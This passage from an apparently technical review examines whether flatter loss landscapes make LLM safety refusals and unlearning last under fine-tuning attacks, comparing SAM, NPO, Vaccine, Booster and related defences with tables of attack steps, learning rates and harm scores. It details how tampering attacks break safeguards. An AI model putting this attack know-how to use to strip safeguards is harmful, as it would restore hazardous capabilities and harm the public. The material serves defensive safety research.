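where Tr(F) is the trace of the Fisher matrix and n is the number of weights. Suppose a model with seven billion weights has eight steep directions, each with curvature λ, and is flat in all the others. A random move then raises the loss by 8λη²/(2n), compared with λη²/2 for a move straight along a steep direction. The second is almost 900 million times larger. Since the rise grows with the square of the distance, random noise would have to move the weights about 30,000 times as far to do the same damage.

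In this example, making the eight directions ten times steeper would greatly weaken the safeguard against an attack that finds them. The random-noise basin would become about three times narrower but would still be far wider than the distance the attack has to cover.

*AsFT* (2025) gives some evidence that real basins are this uneven. It compares the direction in which safety training moved the weights with a harmful direction perpendicular to it. The model stayed safe when the weights moved far along the first direction, but quickly lost its safety when they moved along the second. The paper calls this a "narrow safety basin". But measuring the basin's narrow side requires choosing a harmful direction to test, and an attacker with different data may move the weights in a different one.

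Peng and colleagues had the same problem when they plotted their attack on Llama 2. The attack barely moved the model along a random direction, so they plotted along the line between the original and fine-tuned weights instead. VISAGE, however, uses only random directions.

### Curvature without a correlation

The Fisher matrix can pick out steep directions that random noise misses. Guo and colleagues made the most detailed measurements for refusals, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They made two new versions of each model by training it to refuse harmful requests, one with 256 examples (Align-256) and one with about 10,000 (Align-10k). This was ordinary safety training that didn't aim for flatness. None of the four new versions gave an unsafe answer on their test before further fine-tuning.

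All their later fine-tuning used ordinary instruction data with no harmful examples, so the results concern accidental damage and can't show how long any version would resist a deliberate attack. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers from the Llama versions after training on Alpaca.

| Fine-tuning | Original | Align-256 | Align-10k |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4 | 85.7 | 59.6 |
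| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2 | 74.8 | 67.6 |
| Low-rank adapter, 100 examples | 2.4 | 24.5 | 11.0 |
| Low-rank adapter, 5,000 examples | 44.8 | 58.8 | 31.2 |

Align-10k's Fisher sharpness was about 100 times lower than the original model's in most layers, and Align-10k was safer after three of the four kinds of fine-tuning. The exception was training an adapter on 100 examples, after which the original gave fewer unsafe answers. Each model's sharpness at release is the same whichever fine-tuning follows, so it can't explain why the order changed.

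The results for Qwen were less consistent. Training all the weights on 100 Alpaca examples left 67.5% of Align-10k's answers unsafe, compared with 63.6% of the original's. With Dolly, 67.8% of Align-10k's answers were unsafe, compared with 73.6% of the original's. Align-256 did worse than the original for both models on both datasets, despite starting with a perfect safety score.

Guo and colleagues don't report a correlation between sharpness and damage. Their detailed curvature figures appear to come from Llama alone, and they don't give a sharpness value for Align-256. That leaves essentially one comparison between a sharper model and a flatter one, and the 100-fold difference may mostly reflect more confident refusals, as explained earlier.

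Their theory gives a reason why sharpness alone might fail as a predictor. For a small weight change Δ, they show that

rise in refusal loss ≥ ½λ‖PΔ‖² − C‖Δ‖³

Here PΔ is the part of the change that lies in the steepest directions, λ is the smallest curvature among those directions, and C is a constant. The damage therefore depends on both the curvature of the steep directions and how much the update overlaps with them. If λ falls from 100 to 1 but ‖PΔ‖ rises from 0.1 to 1, the first term is 0.5 in both cases. Guo and colleagues don't measure this overlap.

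Compared with random examples, a second method for choosing examples whose gradients conflict less with safety reduced unsafe answers from 76.2% to 66.7% for the original Llama and from 83.0% to 61.8% for Align-256. For Align-10k, the flattest version, it increased them from 63.4% to 70.6%. Either Align-10k has steep directions that this method misses, or its refusals fail for some other reason.

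Springer and colleagues measured overlap to compare fine-tuning datasets within each of two small models, not to test whether a sharper model breaks sooner than a flatter one. Even in that comparison, a set of 100 Alpaca examples, chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful data, made the models less safe without producing a clearly larger overlap.

A model's surroundings can also appear unchanged after fine-tuning. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) plots the loss of Llama-3-8B on harmful content before and after harmless fine-tuning, and reports a structural difference of 1.46%, compared with 20.37% for general instructions. This is compatible with the elevenfold rise that Guo and colleagues found in one part of the last layer, partly because the 1.46% comes from a correlation between curvatures at different points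 on the plot. If every curvature had risen elevenfold, the correlation would still be perfect and the structural difference would be zero.

### The missing study

Two searches of the preprint literature found no study that correlates a sharpness measure with the number of fine-tuning steps needed to break a model, across more than a handful of models. Such a study could still exist, because the searches didn't cover the rest of the web.

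The nearest substitute is an experiment by Chen and colleagues on general language ability. They trained six versions of a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights: one with ordinary training, two with different strengths of SAM, two with different strengths of a noise method called continuous dropout, and one with their own method, which adds noise to the weights. They then measured how much the loss on ordinary text rose under random noise and after fine-tuning moved the weights a fixed distance.

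In Chen and colleagues' results, flatter models tend to forget less during fine-tuning, but the correspondence is looser than the strict one they describe. At the largest noise level and the longest fine-tuning distance, the rank correlation is 0.6 for fine-tuning on web text and about 0.5 for mathematics and code. Their own method did best on both measures. The main exception was the version with weak dropout, which was the third flattest of the six but forgot the most in all three cases. Its loss rose by 1.9 under noise, compared with 4.4 for ordinary training, but by 7.4 after fine-tuning on web text, compared with 5.5 for ordinary training.

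Six models are too few to estimate a correlation well, and a test of text loss at a fixed distance doesn't measure how many steps it takes to remove a safeguard. A study would need about 29 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 at the usual 5% significance level. TamperBench already has attack results for 21 open-weight models, so adding sharpness measurements to those would be a reasonable start, but models from the same family aren't independent, and raw sharpness is hard to compare across families.

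## Does flattening the forget loss make unlearning last?

Flattening the forget loss made unlearning last longer in the first thorough test, which used short attacks. When another group ran longer attacks, the advantage was small enough to be due to chance, except perhaps at the lowest learning rate. Neither group reported sharpness measurements, so their results are evidence about whether training for flatness helps, but not about whether measured flatness predicts durability.

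### Adding SAM to NPO

Fan and colleagues started from negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to become less likely to produce the text in the forget set. Let r be the probability the model now gives to a passage, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning. The NPO forget loss for that passage is

(2/β) log(1 + rᵝ)

where β is a small constant. Unlearning starts at r = 1. As r falls towards zero, the loss also falls towards zero and the push to forget weakens. Take β = 0.05 and a passage of 100 tokens (words or parts of words). Halving the probability of every token lowers the loss from 27.7 to 1.2, and lowers its slope with respect to the passage's log-probability from 1 to 0.06. Simpler methods keep pushing at full strength and can wreck the model.

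The NPO loss therefore becomes flatter just because the model has forgotten the passage. But an attacker who fine-tunes on the passage lowers the ordinary prediction loss, −log p, where p is the passage's probability. The slope of that loss with respect to log p is −1 however much the model has forgotten, so a flat NPO loss is weak evidence that relearning will be slow.

SAM partly avoids this problem because its search step has the same length ρ however small the slope is. The combined method minimises

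max L_f(w + δ) + λ L_r(w), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

where L_f is the forget loss and L_r is the retain loss. Each update adds λ times the retain gradient at the current weights to the forget gradient at the nearby point that SAM finds. For a single passage, SAM's search moves in the same direction as the first step of a gradient-descent attack. For a batch the directions differ, because NPO gives less weight to passages the model has already forgotten.

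Fan and colleagues also tried four other ways to smooth the forget loss. Randomised smoothing averages the loss over three random changes to the weights. A gradient penalty adds the length of the gradient to the loss, and curvature regularisation adds how much the gradient changes after a small step in the direction that increases the loss. Weight averaging uses the mean of the weights saved every five steps from step 100 of 125 onward.

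### Short attacks on Zephyr

They applied all of these to Zephyr-7B and attacked each version with text from the biology forget set. The table gives unlearning effectiveness, which is one minus accuracy on the biology part of WMDP. A model that guesses at random would score 0.75.

| Method | Before attack | 20 samples | 40 samples | 60 samples | 20 samples, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
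| NPO | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| With SAM | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| With randomised smoothing | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| With curvature regularisation | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| With gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| With weight averaging | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

Every smoothed version resisted every attack better than plain NPO, and none resisted better than the SAM version. *SAUL* (Choi, Yang and Park, 2026), a later paper that uses the same model, reports that the original Zephyr answers 63.7% of the questions correctly. Relative to that baseline, attacks with 20 samples restored about 45% of the lost accuracy under NPO and 11% with SAM. Attacks with 60 samples restored nearly all of it under NPO and 77% with SAM.

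If a model counts as broken once its accuracy passes 60%, the NPO model broke somewhere between 20 and 40 samples, and the SAM version had still not broken at 60 samples. SAM therefore increased the number of samples needed by a factor of at least 1.5, but the attacks didn't use enough samples to show how much larger the factor is.

The number of different samples the attacker used also mattered for the SAM version. It fell to 0.45 after one pass over 60 samples, but only to 0.59 after three passes over 20 samples, which is the same amount of training. NPO ended at 0.37 in both cases.

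SAM also helped two other unlearning methods, GradDiff much more than RMU. After the attacker made one pass over 20 samples, SAM raised effectiveness from 0.45 to 0.65 for GradDiff, which directly raises the prediction loss on the forget set, but only from 0.39 to 0.42 for RMU. Fan and colleagues attribute RMU's smaller gain to the fact that it changes only three of the model's 32 layers, while the attacker can change all of them. NPO with SAM also held up better than plain NPO when the attacker trained on news articles, maths problems or film reviews instead of the forget set.

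### Was flatness the reason?

Fan and colleagues also plotted the loss on the retain set. NPO and its smoothed versions look much alike in those plots, which suggests that the smoothing is specific to the forgotten material. But they give no sharpness value for any model, even in the appendices, so we can't tell from the table's six rows whether unlearning lasted longest in the flattest model.

Two smaller experiments vary the amount of smoothing. In one, Fan and colleagues compared RMU without SAM, RMU with SAM's search limited to layers 5 to 7, and RMU with the search widened to layers 1 to 7. The loss plots became smoother in that order, and the unlearning became more durable. With only three models, the smoothness and durability rankings would match by chance one time in six.

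The other experiment varied the search radius ρ for a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Before the attack, all four versions of the model scored zero on both tests of the forgotten text.

| SAM radius | Verbatim recall after relearning | Knowledge recall after relearning | Knowledge of retained text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SAM | 67.5 | 45.3 | 34.7 |
| 0.001 | 70.9 | 42.5 | 37.4 |
| 0.01 | 58.4 | 38.3 | 35.5 |
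| 0.1 | 53.0 | 40.5 | 23.9 |

If flatness caused durability and a larger radius made the loss flatter, both kinds of recall should fall steadily as the radius grows. Verbatim recall does fall from a radius of 0.001 onwards, but it is higher at the smallest radius than without SAM. Knowledge recall is lowest at a radius of 0.01. At the largest radius, the model also lost about a third of its knowledge of the retained text, so some of its resistance may come from general damage. Fan and colleagues write that a radius of 0.1 prevents effective forgetting, but their table shows complete forgetting and a loss of useful knowledge at that radius.

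General damage to the model is a less likely explanation for the Zephyr results. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, NPO scored 0.44 and NPO with SAM scored 0.42. NPO with weight averaging scored 0.46, and its unlearning still outlasted plain NPO's.

SAM may instead have made the forgetting more thorough. Fan and colleagues also tried to recover the knowledge with adversarial prompts, which don't change the weights. The prompts recovered much of it from the NPO model and none from the SAM version. Under these prompts, the NPO model's predictions for the first few tokens of an answer were still close to the original model's, but the SAM version's predictions were not. If knowledge that prompts can recover is also easier to relearn, SAM could make unlearning more durable by removing more of that knowledge, and flatness would be a side effect.

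### Longer attacks on two checkpoints

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, Rosati and colleagues attacked one model treated with NPO, one treated with NPO and SAM, and seven treated in other ways. They ran each attack three times at each of five learning rates, for up to 510 steps. At the lowest rate, 10⁻⁶, neither NPO model passed 60% accuracy within the limit. The table gives the number of steps needed to pass that threshold at the other rates. The individual runs are reconstructed from the published means and standard deviations. The step counts are consistent with testing every ten steps, and on that assumption only one set of three runs fits each mean and standard deviation.

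| Learning rate | NPO, mean | NPO with SAM, mean | NPO, runs | NPO with SAM, runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 66 | 73 | 60, 60, 80 | 60, 80, 80 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 46 | 46 | 40, 40, 60 | 40, 50, 50 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 40 | 43 | 40, 40, 40 | 40, 40, 50 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 46 | 63 | 20, 50, 70 | 50, 70, 70 |

Over all 12 runs, the SAM version lasted 57 steps on average and plain NPO lasted 50. An attacker who picked the best learning rate for each model would need 43 steps for the SAM version and 40 for plain NPO. That 3-step gap comes from a single run that broke one test later than the others.

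The gap exceeds ten steps only at the highest rate, where results vary a lot. When Rosati and colleagues repeated the attack at that rate on a model treated with ELM, its average went from 20 steps to 33. The 17-step gap between the two NPO models is only slightly larger than that 13-step change. The experiment also includes just one checkpoint of each kind, so more attacks on them would not show how much durability varies when a developer repeats the unlearning.

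The difference is clearer at the lowest learning rate, where neither model broke. After 510 steps, the NPO model had reached 50.6% accuracy and the SAM version 45.6%, with standard deviations of about two points and one point, respectively. In another set of runs, apparently at the same rate, they reached 55.3% and 41.2%. SAM seems to slow an attack that uses a low learning rate, but most of the benefit disappears when the attacker raises the rate.

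### Why the two tests differ

The two groups used different endpoints relative to the original model's accuracy. For Zephyr, 60% is just below the model's accuracy before unlearning, so an attack that reaches it has restored nearly all the lost accuracy. In the tests by Rosati and colleagues, the undefended Llama model started at 48.2% and needed 30 steps to pass 60% at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Every treated model had to regain its lost accuracy and then make the same additional gain. If SAM delays only the recovery, including the additional gain makes its advantage look smaller.

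The attacks also used different data. Fan and colleagues trained on biology texts and then gave the model a multiple-choice exam. Rosati and colleagues trained on 1,020 questions from the exam itself and tested on 255 others, so their attack could also teach the model how to handle the questions. Their attack was also longer. A model that broke at step 40 had seen 240 questions, at six per step, while the Zephyr tests used at most 60 samples. In those tests, SAM's lead over plain NPO shrank from 13 percentage points after 20 samples to 8 after 60, though partly because the NPO model had almost nothing left to recover.

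Fan and colleagues don't state the learning rate of their attacks, which makes the two papers harder to compare. If the rate was low for their model, the papers may agree. A single Adam step at 10⁻⁶ can move a model of this size several times further than SAM's search radius, and higher rates move it further.

The learning rate schedule may also hide part of SAM's benefit. Rosati and colleagues raised the rate gradually over the first tenth of training, which is 51 steps, so a model that broke at step 40 did so before the rate reached its stated value. During this warm-up, the sum of the learning rates so far grows with the square of the number of steps. A defence that doubled the sum needed to break the model would therefore raise the step count by only 41%. Similarly, the gap between 40 and 43 steps corresponds to about 17% more training by this measure, though it still comes from one run.

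It isn't clear which base model the SAM checkpoint came from. Rosati and colleagues name Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct above their results and Llama-3-8B-Instruct in an appendix. They also write that they downloaded the treated models from other groups' releases. One of those groups, Fan and colleagues, used Zephyr for this exam. If one NPO checkpoint was a Llama model and the other a Zephyr model, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SAM.

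Finally, the SAM checkpoint may not have been flatter. Rosati and colleagues did not measure the sharpness of the forget loss or the prediction loss for either model. SAM changed the training objective, which doesn't guarantee a flatter final model.

### Is the order of the defences stable?

A single number could predict durability only if the models broke in roughly the same order under different attacks. Rosati and colleagues' results suggest they do. The table gives the mean number of steps to break for the nine treated models. RR redirects the model's internal representations of harmful material, and SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO.

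| Model | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | Over 510 (30.7%) | 126 | 66 |
| GradDiff | Over 510 (44.4%) | Over 223 | 50 |
| NPO with SAM | Over 510 (45.6%) | 73 | 63 |
| RepNoise | Over 510 (46.8%) | 40 | 33 |
| SimNPO | Over 510 (49.9%) | 63 | 30 |
| NPO | Over 510 (50.6%) | 66 | 46 |
| RMU | Over 510 (55.8%) | 40 | 23 |
| RR | Over 300 | 33 | 23 |
| ELM | 120 | 33 | 20 |

Percentages are accuracies at the limit. "Over" marks a mean that includes at least one run that never broke.

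Nine models make 36 pairs. Thirty pairs have the same order at rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁵, three reverse, and three tie at one of the two rates. Kendall's rank correlation is therefore 0.78. GradDiff's mean of 223 is only a lower bound, but that doesn't affect the correlation because 223 is already the highest value in the column.

The models are harder to rank at the lowest learning rate because seven of them never reached 60% accuracy. Treating those seven as tied gives a correlation of 0.61 with the ranking at the highest rate, although no pair of models reverses order between the two rates. Ranking the seven by their accuracy at the limit, with lower accuracy counting as more durable, gives a correlation of 0.82. The second method uses more information, but it assumes that the models furthest from 60% would also have lasted longest.

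The models' order also stayed mostly the same under a different optimiser. Rosati and colleagues attacked six of the models with Sophia at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Of the 15 pairs, 13 kept the order they had in the main attack at the same rate, one reversed, and one had tied in the main attack.

Most of this agreement comes from large gaps between methods, such as the one between TAR and ELM. The order within the NPO family is much less certain. Still, some models are consistently more durable than others, so there are differences in durability that sharpness could predict. The two methods that lasted longest at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ were TAR, which trains against simulated attacks, and GradDiff, which has no flatness term. A tenth model, from a different family, lasted 126 steps at the highest rate, almost twice as long as TAR. Its developers had filtered hazardous biology out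 of its pretraining data.

### Image models that relearn

Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, found that sharpness can help image classifiers forget. One of their basic methods, NegGrad, lowers the prediction loss on the images to keep and raises it on the images to forget. They proved that, in a simple two-layer network, SAM loses its usual resistance to memorising noise when it trains on the images to forget. In larger networks, SAM balanced forgetting and accuracy better overall, but ordinary training often forgot the chosen images more completely.

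That led them to a method called Sharp MinMax, which splits the network's weights into two groups. It trains one group with SAM on the images to keep, and trains the other to make the loss on the forgotten images as sharp as possible. If unlearning lasted only when the loss on the forgotten images was flat, a network trained this way should relearn them quickly.

They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by retraining each unlearned network for one pass over all the forgotten images. The table gives the rise in accuracy on those images, in percentage points. Sharpness-aware training here means adaptive SAM, which scales its search to the size of each weight.

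| Unlearning method | Ordinary pretraining, rate 0.002 | Ordinary pretraining, rate 0.004 | Sharpness-aware pretraining, rate 0.002 | Sharpness-aware pretraining, rate 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegGrad | 8.6 | 12.8 | 10.3 | 14.7 |
| NegGrad, sharpness-aware | 8.5 | 13.0 | 9.3 | 13.4 |
| Sharp MinMax, ordinary updates | 13.1 | 16.1 | 15.1 | 18.5 |
| Sharp MinMax, sharpness-aware | 8.3 | 12.7 | 8.8 | 12.7 |
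| Random labels | 7.1 | 9.6 | 8.6 | 11.0 |
| Random labels, sharpness-aware | 6.2 | 8.4 | 7.4 | 9.5 |

Tang and Khanna conclude that sharpness-aware unlearning is consistently more resilient, and it was in 17 of their 18 comparisons, which include a third learning rate of 0.003. The exception was at the highest rate, where the sharpness-aware version of NegGrad relearned slightly more after ordinary pretraining. At the other two rates, its advantage was only about 0.1 points.

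Even the favourable cases need caution because Tang and Khanna report the increase in accuracy, not the final level. With NegGrad, the sharpness-aware models had often forgotten less to begin with, so they had less to regain.

Models unlearned using Sharp MinMax with sharpness-aware updates relearned slightly less than those unlearned using sharpness-aware NegGrad, at all three learning rates and under both kinds of pretraining. Deliberately sharpening the loss on the forgotten images did not visibly make unlearning less durable. Tang and Khanna suggest that this sharpening confines the effects of relearning to a small part of the network.

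Flattening the loss during pretraining had the opposite effect from flattening it during unlearning. In 17 of 18 comparisons, networks with sharpness-aware pretraining relearned more than those with ordinary pretraining. This fits the convergence-rate argument that a flatter loss is easier to train on. A developer who used sharpness-aware pretraining before unlearning might make the forgotten material easier to bring back.

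Tang and Khanna quantify flatness, which the two language-model studies do not. They plot the loss around each network and calculate a "basin ratio", the share of plotted points whose loss is within half a standard deviation of the loss at the centre. Networks with sharpness-aware pretraining were flatter by this measure, and so were most networks after sharpness-aware unlearning. However, on the images that were hardest to forget, ordinary NegGrad produced a flatter network than sharpness-aware unlearning did.

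The basin ratio also has a weakness as a measure of sharpness. If the standard deviation is that of the plotted losses, as it seems to be, the ratio depends on the shape of the surface but not on its steepness. For example, w² and 100w² have the same ratio, because multiplying the loss by 100 multiplies the standard deviation by 100 too. Tang and Khanna don't compare the ratios with the amount each network relearned.

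### Flattening the loss that an attacker lowers

SAUL, a method Choi and colleagues introduced in August 2026, avoids the mismatch between NPO's forget loss and the attacker's. It trains the model until its prediction loss on the forget set is above a chosen threshold. A controller reduces the pressure to forget once the loss is high enough, and can switch it off completely.

SAUL applies SAM to both the retain set and the forget set. On the retain set, it looks for the nearby weights with the highest prediction loss and lowers the loss there. On the forget set, it looks for the nearby weights with the lowest prediction loss, where the knowledge would be easiest to recover, and raises the loss there. In theory, this produces the plateau a defender wants.

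SAUL's main experiments measure forgetting and usefulness, not sharpness or relearning. Choi and colleagues state that stability under small weight changes doesn't by itself imply resistance to recovery attacks. SAUL is therefore a promising design for durable unlearning, but its durability hasn't been tested.

Choi and colleagues' results do show that flattening can weaken a model's other abilities. When they tuned several methods to forget the WMDP material equally well, Zephyr's MMLU score fell from 0.581 to 0.542 with SAUL and to 0.414 with the SAM method of Fan and colleagues. In another experiment, they tested versions of SAUL with parts removed, making a small Llama model forget 1% of a set of questions about invented authors. Adding SAM lowered the model's score on other questions from 61.2 to 57.3 without SAUL's controller, but raised it from 66.0 to 72.8 with the controller.

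### Averaging weights and joining models

Weight averaging does not search for bad nearby weights, yet after one pass over 20 samples it protected Zephyr almost as well as SAM did, with an effectiveness of 0.69 against 0.70. Its protection faded faster than SAM's, and after 60 samples it scored 0.40, close to plain NPO's 0.37. Weight averaging may not be a test independent of SAM, because the formula in Fan and colleagues' paper averages weights from the SAM objective, although their results list it as a separate addition to NPO.

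Averaging two good models makes sense only if the weights between them also give a good model. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (Cheng and Amiri, 2026) tested this for unlearning. They unlearned the same original model in different ways, then looked for a straight or curved path between the resulting models along which the model kept its useful knowledge and the forget set stayed forgotten. They measured the barrier, which is how much worse the forgetting gets along the path than at the worse of its two endpoints. They often found paths with almost no barrier.

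A low barrier is a kind of flatness, but only along one path between two unlearned models, so it doesn't measure the sharpness of either model. An attack moves the weights in a different direction, towards weights that restore the forgotten knowledge, and the loss could drop steeply in that direction even if it is level along the path. Models along a smooth path can also differ in important ways. Along one path between two RMU models, the scores for forgotten and retained knowledge barely changed, while a measure of how much the model revealed about its training data varied between −100 and +100.

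Smoothness was also associated with worse unlearning when Cheng and Amiri varied the size of the model and the forget set. The largest barrier was 18.1 for a model with one billion weights that had to forget 1% of the data, and zero for a model with eight billion weights that had to forget 10%. But the larger model and forget set made unlearning less successful, so a developer who compared the two models by smoothness alone would prefer the one that had forgotten less well.

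Cheng and Amiri do report that combining models found along these paths can improve resistance to relearning, which agrees with the early benefit of weight averaging in Zephyr. They also examined the straight line between the original model and the unlearned one, which might be a closer guide to an attack. Moving along this line away from the original model first suppressed word-for-word recall, and deeper forgetting came only later. An attacker who retraced the line would therefore recover knowledge at an uneven rate, which a measurement of sharpness at the unlearned model could easily miss.

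## Does flattening the refusal or harmful loss make refusals last?

Flattening the harmful loss can roughly double the harmful data needed to break a model's refusals, at least when that data is a small part of an otherwise harmless training set. It made almost no difference against stronger attacks whose settings testers tuned for each model. Flattening the refusal loss has worked less well, and in the main retest it made refusals less durable in most cases.

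### Refusals that survive disturbed activations

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, flatten the refusal loss indirectly, through the model's activations, which are the numbers each layer passes to the next. They found that fine-tuning shifts the activations a model produces for harmful requests, and that the shift grows with the share of harmful data. Vaccine therefore trains the model to keep refusing while its activations are disturbed. It solves

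min over w of [ max L_refusal(w, ε), over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ ]

where w is the weights and ε is a disturbance added to the output of every attention layer. This is SAM with activations in place of weights. One pass through the model finds the disturbance that raises the refusal loss fastest, and a second pass trains the weights with that disturbance in place.

A model that tolerates disturbed activations also tolerates some change to its weights. If fine-tuning changes a weight matrix by ΔW, the matrix's output for an input x shifts by ΔWx, so a refusal that survives any shift of length up to ρ in that output also survives any change to the matrix of size up to ρ/‖x‖. Measuring flatness in activations also avoids part of the reparametrization problem, because multiplying an attention head's value matrix by a constant and dividing its output matrix by the same constant doesn't change the head's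 output.

In the main test, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for 4,000 steps on 900 film reviews to classify and 100 harmful examples. The harm score, again the percentage of answers to new malicious requests that a moderation model flagged, was 48.2% with Vaccine and 55.2% with ordinary safety training.

Most of that gap may have existed before the attack. The Vaccine model scored 43.8% before fine-tuning, so it had never refused reliably, and the attack added only 4.4 points. The paper gives no starting score for the ordinary model. However, when the researchers fine-tuned that model with a strong penalty on changing important weights, its harm score was 50.6% regardless of the share of harmful data, so it probably started near there. If so, the attack added about 4.6 points, almost the same as with Vaccine.

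In another set of runs, with 5% harmful data, the ordinary model's harm score passed 50% between 2,000 and 4,000 steps, and the Vaccine model's between 6,000 and 8,000. The Vaccine model therefore took roughly 1.5 to 4 times as many steps to pass 50%, though some of that delay again comes from its lower starting score.

The radius ρ controls how large a disturbance the model must withstand. The table shows Huang and colleagues' results for different values of ρ. The rise in refusal loss is the loss at the last step of fine-tuning minus the loss at the first.

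| Radius ρ | Rise in refusal loss | Harm score after attack (%) | Film-review accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0397 | 54.4 | 94.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.0259 | 56.8 | 95.0 |
| 1 | 0.0028 | 54.4 | 94.4 |
| 2 | 0.0014 | 49.0 | 93.6 |
| 5 | 0.0012 | 46.2 | 92.8 |
| 10 | 0.0012 | 44.2 | 89.0 |

When the radius increased from 0.01 to 1, the rise in refusal loss shrank about 14-fold, but the harm score did not change. Sharpness is supposed to predict how much the refusal loss will rise during an attack. Here, even a perfect prediction of that rise would not have helped predict how the two models' harm scores compared.

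The likely reason is that the refusal loss is measured on the refusals the model trained on, while the harm score is measured on new requests. Even the largest final loss in this experiment, 0.0437, corresponds to a probability of about 96% for each token of the memorised refusals. A model can still reproduce those refusals yet answer a new harmful request. Anyone who measures the sharpness of a refusal loss should therefore use requests that were not in the safety training.

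Random disturbances worked less well than worst-case ones. Noise strong enough to lower the harm score to 37.2% also cut film-review accuracy to 56.4%, when guessing would score about 50%.

Nguyen and colleagues retested Vaccine while evaluating Antibody. They noticed that some earlier work had used overlapping data for safety training, attack and evaluation, so they built three separate sets. When a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, Vaccine did worse than ordinary safety training in seven of ten combinations of model and task. On Llama-2-7B, its average harm score over four tasks was 40.9%, compared with 33.6% for ordinary training. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of flatness, because Vaccine also merges its low-rank adapter into the model and starts a new one for fine-tuning, which could itself affect durability. Still, the results give little reason to think that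 this kind of flatness protects refusals.

### Limiting how far the harmful loss can fall

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Booster*, work on the harmful loss instead. Their method needs two datasets, one of harmful requests with refusals and one of harmful requests with harmful answers. It minimises

L_refusal(w) + λ [ L_harm(w) − L_harm(w − αu) ]

where u is the gradient g of the harmful loss divided by its length. The bracket is the amount by which one small attack step of length α would lower the harmful loss, and λ sets how heavily the training penalises it.

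Differentiating the bracket exactly would require second derivatives, so Booster treats u as fixed. Each update then follows the gradient of the refusal loss plus

λ [ ∇L_harm(w) − ∇L_harm(w − αu) ]

For a small α, the difference between these two gradients is about αHu, where H is the Hessian of the harmful loss. The vector αHu is also the gradient of α‖g‖, so Booster approximately trains the model to have a smaller harmful gradient, which is the small-slope strategy.

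If that were the whole explanation, only the product of λ and α would matter. But the harm score after an attack was 4.7% with λ = 5 and α = 0.01, and 26.0% with λ = 1 and α = 0.1, which doubles the product. The second score is about the same as without the extra term. The harm score without the extra term varies across three tables (27.0%, 31.8% and 33.7%), but not by enough to explain the difference between the two settings. Either a step of 0.1 is too long for the approximation to hold, or Booster does something besides shorten the gradient.

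Increasing the pressure towards flatness helped only up to a point. Raising λ to 20 lowered the harm score to 5.2%, but raising it to 100 gave a score of 77.2%, far worse than with no defence. Huang and colleagues suggest that a very large λ stops the model from learning to refuse. They don't report the gradient length for these settings, so it isn't clear whether the worst model was also the flattest.

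The main tests used Llama-2-7B, with 10% harmful data mixed into film reviews. The table shows the harm score after attacks of different lengths.

| Fine-tuning examples | Steps | Ordinary safety training (%) | Booster (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 13.6 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 33.7 | 8.3 |
| 1,500 | 3,000 | 63.9 | 20.1 |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 74.0 | 33.6 |
| 2,500 | 5,000 | 75.3 | 50.9 |

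The ordinary model reached a harm score of about 34% after 2,000 steps and the Booster model after 4,000, so Booster doubled the steps needed to do that much damage. The doubling is only an estimate, because each row is a separate run with a different amount of data. The number of harmful examples seems to matter more than their share of the dataset. With 200 harmful examples, the Booster model's harm score was 25.5% when those examples made up a fifth of the data and 33.6% when they made up a tenth.

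Booster also worked on other models. After the 2,000-step attack, the harm score on Gemma-2-9B was 11.2% with Booster and 64.3% without it. On Qwen2-7B, the scores were 1.6% and 25.5%. Booster helped much less on Llama-2-7B when the harmless part of the data was general instructions and the attack ran for 100 passes over the data, or about 7,000 steps. The harm score was then 36.7% with Booster and 40.7% without it.

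Unlike Vaccine, Booster still worked when Nguyen and colleagues retested it on separate datasets. After fine-tuning on maths problems with 20% harmful data, Llama-2-7B had a harm score of 9.1% with Booster and 23.9% without. But the result depended on having plenty of safety data. Booster's harm score averaged 13.1% over three tasks when each of its datasets had about 5,000 examples, and rose to 39.3% when each had 1,000.

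### A flat harmful loss that is also low

Booster is evidence that flattening the harmful loss can protect a model without the higher starting loss that gave protection in the one-weight example at the beginning. Before safety training, Llama-2-7B had a harmful loss of 1.582. Ordinary safety training raised it to 3.920, but Booster raised it only to 1.736. The Booster model still lasted longer, because its harmful loss fell more slowly during the attack. After 2,000 steps, the ordinary model's harmful loss was lower than the Booster model's.

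This is some of the best evidence that the slope of the harmful loss matters, but it doesn't fit the idea of a high plateau in that loss. The Booster model stays close to the pretrained model, which already gave harmful text a fairly high probability. Its gradient may be small mainly because it has little left to learn.

A model with such a low harmful loss could still refuse because the loss is an average over all the tokens in an answer. Suppose a harmful answer has 100 tokens and 99 of them keep their original average loss of 1.582. A loss of 17 on the first token would then raise the average to only 1.736. That loss corresponds to a probability of about one in 24 million, so the model would almost never begin such an answer, even though it could continue one fluently. Huang and colleagues don't report the loss token by token, so this explanation is only a possibility. If it is right,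 the average harmful loss and its sharpness mostly describe the parts of the answer that the safeguard doesn't control.

### Antibody's two stages

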